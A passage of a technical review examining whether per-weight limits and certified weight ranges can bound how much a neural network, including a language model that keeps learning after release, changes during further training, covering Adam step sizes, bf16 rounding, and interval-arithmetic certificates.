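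The typical case suits accidental errors such as rounding, but a guarantee must use the worst case because it has to hold for any update training produces, including one whose changes are coordinated. Within a row, each weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If an optimizer step uses a single token and moves every weight by ε against its gradient, the changes either all match the signs of the inputs or all oppose them, and either pattern reaches the bound. A batch of many tokens mixes different inputs, which weakens this alignment but does not make the signs random.

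The 8 percent figure also depends on the size of the ordinary inputs. If they were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the outlier would account for 48 percent of the worst case. A developer would therefore have to measure real activations before deciding how much the outlier matters.

Even so, the limit prevents changes to this matrix from removing the outlier's effect. If the outlier's weight is 0.8, it contributes 80 to the output, and deleting it would remove all 80. No permitted change to this matrix can shift the output by more than 1.2, or 1.5 percent of that, so changing the other weights in the row cannot cancel the massive activation either.

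A guarantee for one matrix does not extend to the whole model, because changes to earlier matrices can still shrink the input of 100. Suppose that input is the product of a 10 from the gate projection and a 10 from the up projection. If each could fall by the full 4.1, the product would drop to about 35.

### From one matrix to the whole model

Tsai and colleagues extended the bound to simple feed-forward networks, which have no attention or skip connections. Let z be the input to the last matrix. Each final score can change by up to ε·Σ|z_k|, and one score can rise while another falls, so the gap between two scores can change by up to twice as much. The top answer is certain to stay on top only if it leads by more than 2ε·Σ|z_k|. In a language model with 4,096 normalized coordinates and ε = 0.001, this threshold could be as high as 8.2, which would require the most likely token to be about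 3,600 times as probable as the runner-up.

A change in an earlier layer can grow on its way to the output. If every input to a matrix shifts by up to d, an output shifts by up to d times the sum of the absolute weights in its row. For a change in layer N of an L-layer network, the gap between answers i and j therefore changes by at most

ε · Σ_k|z_k| · R_(N+1) · … · R_(L−1) · Σ_k|W_ik − W_jk|

Here z is the input to layer N, each R is the largest row sum of absolute weights in a later layer, and W is the last matrix. A row of 4,096 weights with an average magnitude of 0.01 has a sum of 41, so three such layers multiply the bound by nearly 70,000. When all the layers change together, their contributions add up, and each must include the effect of activations enlarged by earlier changes. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) bounds the effect of rounding errors with the same layer-by-layer approach.

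Knowing only a network's shape gives a much weaker result. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) proves one for networks with L hidden layers whose parameters all lie between −1 and 1 and whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. If no parameter moves by more than ε, the output changes by at most

ε·(L + 1)·(p_0 + 1)·(p_1 + 1) · … · (p_L + 1)

where p_0 is the number of inputs and the other p's are the widths of the hidden layers. With 100 inputs and two hidden layers of width 100, the factor multiplying ε is about 3 million. An ε of 0.001 then guarantees only that the output will not move by more than about 3,000.

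Bounds for transformers can be far larger still. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) studied Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. These bounds matter for weights too, because changing an early weight changes the input to later layers. The researchers constrained every weight matrix during training, removed normalization and modified attention, which ordinarily has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. A 145-million-parameter model with a bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2 percent of the time, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10^264. A guarantee that used this factor would permit only changes too small for a 32-bit number to represent.

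The model stayed far from this worst case. Its largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The figure of 10^264 mostly reflects how loose the method is, because multiplying the bounds of successive layers assumes that each layer passes on its change in the direction the next layer amplifies most, which hardly ever happens in practice.

Another way to test a limit is to search for a harmful update within it. Tsai and colleagues repeatedly moved every weight a small distance in the direction that raised the loss. After each step, they brought any weight that had moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Small networks trained in the ordinary way to read handwritten digits were fragile under 200 such steps. Finding a harmful update proves that the limit is too loose, but failing to find one doesn't prove that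 the limit is safe. For a large model, the worst case lies between the damage from the best known attack and an upper bound that may be enormous.

### Dividing a budget among the weights

Any limit must also leave the model room to learn. To compare rules for setting limits, let s_i, the sensitivity of weight i, be the fastest the loss can change as that weight moves, anywhere in the permitted region. If weight i may move by up to r_i, the loss can rise by at most Σ s_i·r_i. An overseer who accepts a rise of τ can choose any ranges that keep this sum within τ.

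For a uniform limit, the permitted range is

ε = τ / Σ s_i

For a fitted limit, one natural choice is the box with the largest volume. The volume is proportional to the product of the ranges. When the sum of the terms s_i·r_i is fixed, their product is largest if they are all equal, so each of the n weights uses an equal share of the budget:

r_i = τ / (n·s_i)

For two weights and a budget of τ = 1, the rules give these ranges:

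| Rule | Weight with sensitivity 1 | Weight with sensitivity 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform limit | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Largest box | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

Fitting makes the first weight's range 500 times as large and only halves the second's. The gain is this large because half of the weights are extremely sensitive. In general, fitting multiplies a weight's range by the average sensitivity divided by that weight's own sensitivity. With a million weights of sensitivity 1 and a single weight of sensitivity 1,000, the average is only 1.001, so the ranges of the ordinary weights grow by 0.1 percent.

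If a few weights hold a share p of the total sensitivity, fitting multiplies the room for all the others by about 1/(1 − p). In the down-projection example, the outlier holds 8 percent of the total, so the other weights get 9 percent more room. A share of 50 percent would double their room, and a share of 99 percent would multiply it by 100.

In quantization research, the SpQR study traced most of the rounding error in some matrices to 1 percent of the weights. Outliers seem to matter much more by this measure, which adds squared errors and so favors them in the same way as the typical case above. The table applies both approaches to the down-projection example, keeping the worst-case change at 1.20 in the second row and the typical change at 0.10 in the third.

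| Rule | Range of each ordinary weight | Range of the outlier's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform limit | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fitted to the worst case | 0.0011 | 0.0000011 |
| Fitted to random changes | 0.0096 | 0.0000096 |

Fitting the limits to each weight's sensitivity lets ordinary weights change almost ten times as much if the changes are random, but barely more if the changes may all push the same way. The success of quantization methods that protect a few sensitive weights is therefore weak evidence that fitted limits would allow much larger changes in training.

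The largest box may not be the best one for learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found their most useful boxes before the search reached the largest ones, apparently because the boxes later grew mainly along weights with little influence on the output.

### What a relative limit allows

A relative limit lets each weight move by up to a fraction ρ of its own size, which gives the bound

|Δy_j| ≤ ρ·Σ_k |W_jk·x_k|

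In the down-projection example, suppose the outlier's weight is 0.8 and every other weight is 0.01. If each weight can change by at most 1 percent of its own value, the outlier's weight can change by up to 0.008 and each of the others by up to 0.0001. The output can then change by up to 0.91, and the outlier's weight accounts for 88 percent of that, compared with 8 percent under the uniform limit.

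The relative limit better protects the near-zero weights in a super weight's column, where Ren and colleagues found that even small errors are harmful. A uniform limit of 0.001 would let a weight of 0.0005 triple, whereas a relative limit of 1 percent would let it change by at most 0.000005.

A uniform limit of 0.001 is also fairly generous for ordinary weights, because they are small. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured weights in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found median magnitudes between 0.0098 and 0.0177. A change of 0.001 is therefore about 6 to 10 percent of a typical weight. Around one weight in twenty is so close to zero that an update within the limit could set it to zero or reverse its sign.

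### Adam already takes nearly equal steps

A uniform limit on each training step would hardly restrict Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by about

Δw = −η·m/√v

where η is the learning rate. If a weight's gradient stays at the same value g, then m is g and √v is the magnitude of g, so the weight moves by η at every step however large g is.

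Gradients do vary in practice, and Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step can never exceed

η·√((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂))

apart from any weight decay. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly the two averages forget old gradients. With the defaults in PyTorch, a widely used software library, the maximum is 10η. With the settings used for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, it is 1.41η. Reaching even two-thirds of the larger maximum took an artificial sequence of 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a dozen large ones. Steps are often smaller than η, because gradients that keep changing sign cancel in m.

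Adam therefore does nothing to protect sensitive weights, unlike the curvature-based methods that Subramanian and colleagues analyzed. Plain gradient descent is worse for these weights because its steps grow with the gradient and have no fixed maximum. Under gradient descent, a uniform limit would mainly constrain the weights with the largest gradients.

### Small steps add up

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers, commonly uses a learning rate of around 0.000003. At that rate, Adam can move a weight by 0.001 in about 330 steps if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. If the direction were random at each step, the same move would typically take about 110,000. A model that keeps learning after release could take either number of steps, so limiting each step does not limit the total change.

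The remedy is to measure each weight's change from a fixed reference, its value w₀ when someone last evaluated the model. After each step, the training software moves any weight outside the interval from w₀ − ε to w₀ + ε back to the nearest edge. Tsai and colleagues' attack and the certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues both work this way. Because Adam's steps are nearly equal in size, the first weights to reach the edge will be those whose gradients have been most consistent, whether or not those weights are sensitive.

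Resetting w₀ with every release would let the permitted changes add up again, as they could in the 107 edits to Llama-2-7B. Resetting is reasonable after a full new evaluation. Otherwise, the developer and the auditor both have to keep a complete copy of the old weights.

### Rounding can hide an update or enlarge it

Developers usually run language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighboring bf16 values grows with their size, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the value. Rounding to the nearest one discards any change smaller than half a gap, if the weight starts at a bf16 value. Here is what happens to a change of 0.001:

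| Weight | Gap to the next bf16 value | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.00195 | 0.00195 |
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00098 |

After rounding to bf16, the weight of 0.8 is unchanged, and the weight of 0.01 keeps nearly all of its change. The weight of 0.3 moves almost twice as far as the 0.001 limit allows, even though the optimizer's update was within the limit. An auditor should therefore check the stored values. If that check enforced the limit strictly, no weight of 0.25 or more could change, because even the next bf16 value would be too far away. The storage format would then freeze the largest weights regardless of their sensitivity.

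Whether a discarded change is permanently lost depends on the training setup. Most systems for reinforcement learning keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which the optimizer updates, and round it to bf16 to run the model. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the rounded weights stayed identical from one step to the next, although about 99 percent of the gradients were not zero. The master copy accumulates the small changes until they are large enough to change the rounded weights. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 steps in the same direction to reach a new bf16 value, while a weight of 0.8 needs about 650. Without a master copy, the changes never accumulate. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports this problem in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

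Many weights still look unchanged after a whole training run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after further training in *The Path Not Taken*. Reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the bf16 weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. They argue that rounding cannot be the only reason, partly because the master copy accumulates small changes. Five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model also changed similar sets of weights, despite using different data and methods. In one layer, 55 to 60 percent of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with the 37 to 47 percent expected if the changes had been independent.

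The visible changes also tended to fall outside the principal weights, which Liu, Pang and colleagues had found to be especially sensitive to noise. This might mean that reinforcement learning changes sensitive weights less than supervised fine-tuning does. But if principal weights are larger than average, rounding would hide more of their changes, and the pattern might be weaker in the master copy.

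Weight changes too small to survive rounding to bf16 can still have large effects. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained a model on logic puzzles with a learning rate of 0.000001. On 64 puzzles, a single optimizer step raised accuracy from 17 to 84 percent when the model ran in 32 bits, while the bf16 version stayed at 19 percent through three steps. If this was Adam's first step, no weight moved by more than about 0.000001, a limit a thousand times tighter than 0.001. The gain may reflect a change in how the model presents its answers more than a new ability to reason, but its behavior changed drastically either way. Accuracy improved because the training rewarded correct answers, and a harmful objective might change behavior just as quickly.

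A tight relative limit on weight changes would not have prevented the differences Gao and Gao found between bf16 models and their master copies. In normal training runs, the bf16 model lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master copy. Some finished master copies scored 12 to 50 points lower than their bf16 versions, although rounding changed no weight by more than 0.4 percent.

In the same study, Gao and Gao compared coordinated changes with random ones by replacing ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding, which rounds each weight up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. Stochastic rounding can move a weight by almost a full gap, while ordinary rounding can move it by at most half a gap. Yet the log-probabilities that the master copy and the bf16 model assigned to each token differed by only about 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 to 0.45 under ordinary rounding. Ordinary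 rounding holds back training updates, so its errors reinforce one another, while random errors mostly cancel.

A rule for online updates therefore has to specify which copy of the weights it covers. An auditor who sees only the bf16 files might find almost no change even though the master copy has moved steadily away from the version that passed evaluation. If the developer later releases the master copy in a more precise format, all the hidden changes will take effect at once.

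## Can limits be fitted to each weight and certified?

Fitting limits to individual weights requires finding a safe range for each one. Most research on this comes from continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without forgetting how to do earlier ones. The field's best-known method only penalizes changes to important weights. Newer methods compute a range for each weight, with a proof that the network keeps a stated level of performance as long as every weight stays within its range. So far, the proofs cover small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

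### A penalty is not a limit

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. It first estimates how much each weight matters to the old task. While the network learns a new task, training then minimizes

L_new(w) + (λ/2)·Σ_i F_i·(w_i − w*_i)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, w*_i is the weight's value after the old task, and λ is the strength of the penalty. F_i is the weight's Fisher information, which is an average of squared gradients:

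F_i = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)²

The average covers inputs x from the old task and answers y drawn from the model's own predictions. Squaring prevents positive and negative gradients from canceling, so F_i can be large even when training has brought the average gradient close to zero. In a well-trained model, F_i approximates the curvature of the loss, so the penalty roughly tracks the rise in the old task's loss. SqueezeLLM (Kim et al.) uses nearly the same estimate to decide which weights need the most precision.

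The penalty reduces a weight's movement but does not prevent it. If the new task applies a constant gradient g to a weight, the weight moves until the penalty's gradient cancels g, at a distance of g/(λF_i). With λF_i = 100, a gradient of 1 moves the weight by 0.01, and a gradient of 50 moves it by 0.5.

The Fisher information also describes the model only near its old weights, and importance can change as the weights move. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves a related result about safety training, that under certain conditions fine-tuning on an unrelated task degrades safety. The fine-tuning looks harmless at first because its gradients initially have little component along the directions that matter most for safety.

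*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) compared EWC, which penalizes weight changes, with hard limits on each weight. The researchers trained a small network to play Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a small grid without falling into holes, then retrained it on a layout with different hole positions. The agent learned the second layout perfectly under every method. When returned to the first layout, it still avoided the holes in one of ten runs after unrestricted retraining, in six of ten with EWC, and in all ten when the researchers kept each weight within a certified range. Their proof required a complete list of the dangerous moves, which is possible in a tiny grid but not in open-ended conversation.

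### Calculating with ranges

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, replaced the penalty with hard limits. Their algorithm, InterContiNet, gives each weight its own radius ε and confines it to the interval from W − ε to W + ε. It then computes an upper bound on the old task's loss that holds for every combination of weights within these intervals.

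The bound comes from interval arithmetic, which uses ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. To multiply two ranges, we calculate the four products of their ends and take the smallest and largest as the ends of the new range.

In the earlier example, the output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 2 and 0.1 and inputs of 1 and 10. If w₁ can be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, the first product lies between 1.9 and 2.1. If w₂ can be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.11, the second lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The output therefore lies between 2.8 and 3.2.

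Suppose the next layer multiplies this output by a weight between −0.6 and −0.4. Multiplying each end of the output's range by each end of the weight's range gives −1.68, −1.12, −1.92 and −1.28, so the result lies between −1.92 and −1.12. Repeating steps like this through the whole network gives a range for the score of every possible answer.

The worst case for an example combines the lowest score for the correct answer with the highest scores for all the others. If the correct answer scores between 2.8 and 3.2 and its only rival between 1.0 and 2.5, the network gets the example right for every permitted combination of weights. If the rival's range extends to 2.9, the example counts as an error, even though no single combination may produce both extremes. The share of examples that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

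InterContiNet trains the network on the first task as usual, then gives each weight a wide interval and shrinks the intervals until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. In one test on images of clothing, the network's accuracy was 95.3 percent, so a fraction of 95 percent guaranteed an accuracy of about 90.5 percent. During each later task, every weight must stay in its interval and the new intervals must lie inside the old ones, so the first guarantee still holds after any number of tasks.

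InterContiNet's accuracy was competitive with EWC's. Wołczyk and colleagues split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five pairs that a network learned one after another. In the hardest version, where the network had to choose among all ten digits at the end, InterContiNet averaged 40.7 percent and EWC 18.9 percent. A method that trains the new network to imitate the old one's outputs reached 49.4 percent.

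On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the guarantees were very weak. The researchers required the network to keep only 10 percent of its accuracy on each task, and in two of the three versions each task had two possible answers, so guessing would do better. The guarantees also covered only the training examples, not new ones from the same source. The network's actual performance was similar to EWC's.

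### Searching for the largest safe box

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues turned the search for safe ranges into a more general problem. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region of weight values that contains the current weights and in which every point satisfies

average of φ ≤ δ

The function φ scores the model on one example, where lower is better, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. In the experiments, φ is one minus the accuracy, so δ = 0.1 requires at least 90 percent accuracy on the old task.

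The current weights alone would form such a region but would leave no room to learn. The researchers therefore look for the largest region. Searching over every possible shape is intractable, so they mainly use boxes, which have a lower and an upper edge for each weight, and bound the error with interval arithmetic. The search for the largest box maximizes

size of the box + λ·(δ − bound on the worst average error)

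The search alternates between two steps. One moves the edges of the box to increase the whole expression. The other raises λ when the bound exceeds δ and lowers it when the bound is below δ. A high λ makes the search shrink the box wherever that lowers the bound most, while a low λ lets the box grow. This is a primal-dual method, with the edges as the primal variables and λ as the dual variable.

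The search uses the average probability of the correct answer in place of accuracy, because accuracy jumps whenever an answer changes from wrong to right and so gives gradients nothing to follow. The last box may still slightly violate the requirement, so a final step recalculates the bound with real accuracy before issuing a certificate. Unlike EWC's penalty, λ plays no part in later training, so no gradient from a new task can outweigh it.

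Enforcing the limits takes very little computation. Any training method can produce the update, and the software then clamps each weight to its own range, just as it would under a uniform limit. With several old tasks, each weight has to stay where all its ranges overlap. On two MNIST tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, of which the search took 13. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

### Allowing for a finite sample

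A box that works on 1,000 examples might fail on the next 1,000. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore require a safety margin. For a measure such as accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√(ln(1/β) / (2N))

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted probability that the certificate is wrong. With β = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 points for 10,000. Certifying 90 percent accuracy from 1,000 examples thus requires a guaranteed 93.9 percent on those examples.

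This margin is valid only if the examples had no influence on the choice of box. The paper's method requires held-out examples, but its algorithm lists the same data set for training the model and for finding the box. The search also saves multiple boxes. In the language experiments, it saved one every 20 steps for 700 steps, or 35 in total. For all 35 certificates to hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the margin for 1,000 examples would have to rise from 3.9 to 5.7 points.

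### Which weights the experiments changed

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe their method as applicable, in principle, to models of any size. Their experiments updated far fewer weights than a language model contains:

| Experiment | Old task | New tasks | Weights that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | One pair of digits | Further pairs | All weights of a small image network |
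| Split-CIFAR-10 | One pair of object classes | Further pairs | Only the classifier on top of ResNet18, a larger image network |
| Hate speech | Comments in the Jigsaw data set | Five other data sets, one at a time | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model |
| Sentiment | Reviews in English | Text in other languages | One linear layer on top of a frozen language model |

Only the Split-MNIST experiment certified a whole network. That network had two convolutional layers, with a combined 1,800 weights, and one dense layer. For Split-CIFAR-10, the layers that process the image stayed frozen. The main text describes the classifier as a single linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a small multilayer network.

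In the version of Split-CIFAR-10 where the model classifies each picture as showing an animal or not, the method was consistently more accurate than EWC and the other baselines. However, its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the baselines' measured accuracy.

In the two language experiments, a frozen model turned each text into an embedding, a vector that summarizes it, and only the linear layer on top of the embedding was trained. For hate speech, the researchers tried embedding models from five companies. Training inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new data set and sometimes matched or beat an EWC baseline. It always gave a non-trivial guarantee for the Jigsaw comments. In the sentiment test, accuracy with embeddings from Google, Voyage AI and OpenAI was about the same as the EWC baseline's, and occasionally higher.

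These results are encouraging for developers who only retrain a classifier. But they provide no evidence about super weights or other outlier weights in a transformer, because no weight inside a language model changed. A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval arithmetic, because its inputs are fixed and the computed range for each score is therefore exact.

### The largest box is not the most useful

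The search favors weights with little influence on the output, which can severely limit learning. In the hardest version of Split-MNIST, a network confined to a box from the standard search reached only 20 percent accuracy on the second pair of digits, no better than guessing among the four digits it had seen.

When the researchers had a small sample of the next task, they estimated which weights it would need, froze the other 82.5 percent, and searched for a box around the unfrozen weights. This raised average accuracy on the second pair substantially, to 73 percent. Without such a sample, they froze the 5 percent of weights that mattered most to the old task, which raised average accuracy to 39 percent. In both cases, accuracy varied widely between runs.

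If a model learns from whatever its users send, its limits may leave the wrong weights room to change, because there is no reliable sample of its next task to fit them to. A developer who plans to add a language can collect a sample in advance.

A box also cannot represent trade-offs between weights. Suppose one input always lies between 95 and 105 and another between 45 and 55. Raising the first weight by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.02 changes the output by at most 0.15, because the two effects nearly cancel. A box that allows this update must also allow both weights to rise, which could change the output by 2.15.

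*InTAct* (Krukowski, Helm and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting changes in a layer's output rather than in its weights. The method records the usual range of each input on old tasks, uses interval arithmetic to bound how far an update could shift the layer's output for inputs in those ranges, and penalizes that bound during training.

Their method would need to change for a model with massive activations. By default, it excludes the highest and lowest 5 percent of values from each recorded range. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so they would usually fall outside that range, where the guarantee quickly weakens.

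### Early layers may barely move

Interval arithmetic never gives a range that is too narrow, but it can give one that is far too wide. Suppose two neurons copy the same value, which lies between 2.8 and 3.2, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4.

Such errors grow with depth. If input k of a matrix is uncertain by r_k and weight W_jk by ε_jk, then output j is uncertain by

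Σ_k (|W_jk|·r_k + ε_jk·|x_k| + ε_jk·r_k)

The first term carries forward the uncertainty from earlier layers. As in the bound for a uniform limit, a single large matrix can multiply it by about 40. Krukowski and colleagues limited their guarantee to the classifier because this growth would have made bounds through their whole image transformer too loose.

A range in an early layer therefore uses much more of the permitted error than an equal range in a late layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a deep enough network, the early layers would be effectively frozen, leaving most of the room to learn near the output.

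Most known super weights are in the first few layers. Llama-7B's is in the third of 32, so its uncertainty would have to pass through 29 more layers. Nobody has computed a certified box for such a model, but it would probably allow almost no change to the super weight or to thousands of harmless weights around it. The harmless weights' ranges would be narrow mainly because the bounds are loose, so a narrow certified range in an early layer would be weak evidence that a weight is sensitive.

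The gated feed-forward block would increase the uncertainty because it multiplies two uncertain values. If the gate and up projections each produce a value between 19 and 21, their product lies between 361 and 441. An uncertainty of 1 in each factor becomes about 40 in the product, which the super weight then passes on to the residual stream.

The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also assumes activation functions that never change direction, but SiLU falls to about −0.28 before it rises. For inputs between −3 and 0, its lowest value lies inside the range, so checking only the two ends would miss it. Checking the minimum as well easily fixes this. Keeping the bounds tight through dozens of layers of attention and normalization is much harder.

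### What a certificate covers

A certificate guarantees one measured property for one source of examples. In the hate speech experiment, the guarantee covered average accuracy on comments like those in Jigsaw. Without violating it, the updated classifier could get worse on other kinds of comments, or change its answers on individual Jigsaw comments as long as the average stayed high enough.

Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and compared its answers with the original model's. Accuracy on questions outside medicine rose by 1.1 points even though 9.9 percent of the answers changed, so a certificate for average accuracy would have allowed this update.

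Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest their method could be used in predetermined change control plans, in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers describe future software changes in advance. A manufacturer could include a certified box in its plan and retrain the model on new data without repeating the full evaluation each time.

Certified limits would work best for preserving performance on the original patients. If a hospital retrains a model because its patients have changed, the certificate still covers only the old ones, and the hospital would need a separate test for the new ones.

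Preserving a chatbot's refusal to help with dangerous requests would be even harder. The developer would need a score that accurately measures refusal, examples that represent future requests, and a bound that covers whole responses, in which one changed token can alter everything after it.

### Certificates for language models in 2026

No one seems to have published a certified box for all the weights of a large transformer. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, came closer with GPT-2 (124 million parameters). Scrivens allowed changes only to 147,456 LoRA parameters and limited their total distance from the starting point, rather than limiting each parameter separately. An update counted as safe if perplexity stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3.

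Scrivens calculates how far the weights can safely move by dividing the permitted rise in perplexity by the fastest rate at which perplexity can change. All 50 random updates within the chosen distance were safe. But Scrivens estimated this rate from 100 random directions and multiplied it by five as a precaution, so the guarantee holds only if the result is at least as high as the true rate. With a proven rate, the guarantee covered at most 17,408 parameters.

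Sampling random directions is a poor way to find the fastest rate at which perplexity can change. If perplexity changed linearly, its slope in a typical random direction among 147,456 parameters would be only about 1/384 of the steepest slope. Scrivens left a further margin by using a distance of 2.53, when the estimated rate would have allowed about 97. Whether that margin is enough depends on how perplexity changes in the worst direction, and training is much more likely than random sampling to move the weights that way.

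Usama and Qadir instead certify finished updates, on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the inputs whose answers should change. After training, a statistical test compares the old and new models on other inputs, without needing the correct answers. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed too many answers to pass. When training also penalized differences from the old model's answers on sample prompts, updates passed the test with a 5 percent limit on changed answers, after a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons.

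This approach avoids interval bounds, so a model's depth does not matter. Unlike a box, it certifies only one update at a time, and the permitted changes add up. After 20 updates, each certified at 5 percent, the combined bound reaches 100 percent and no longer limits how far the model can have drifted from the original.

The certificates also work only for outputs such as multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, just grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of the unmodified model's responses. No update passed the test in that setting.
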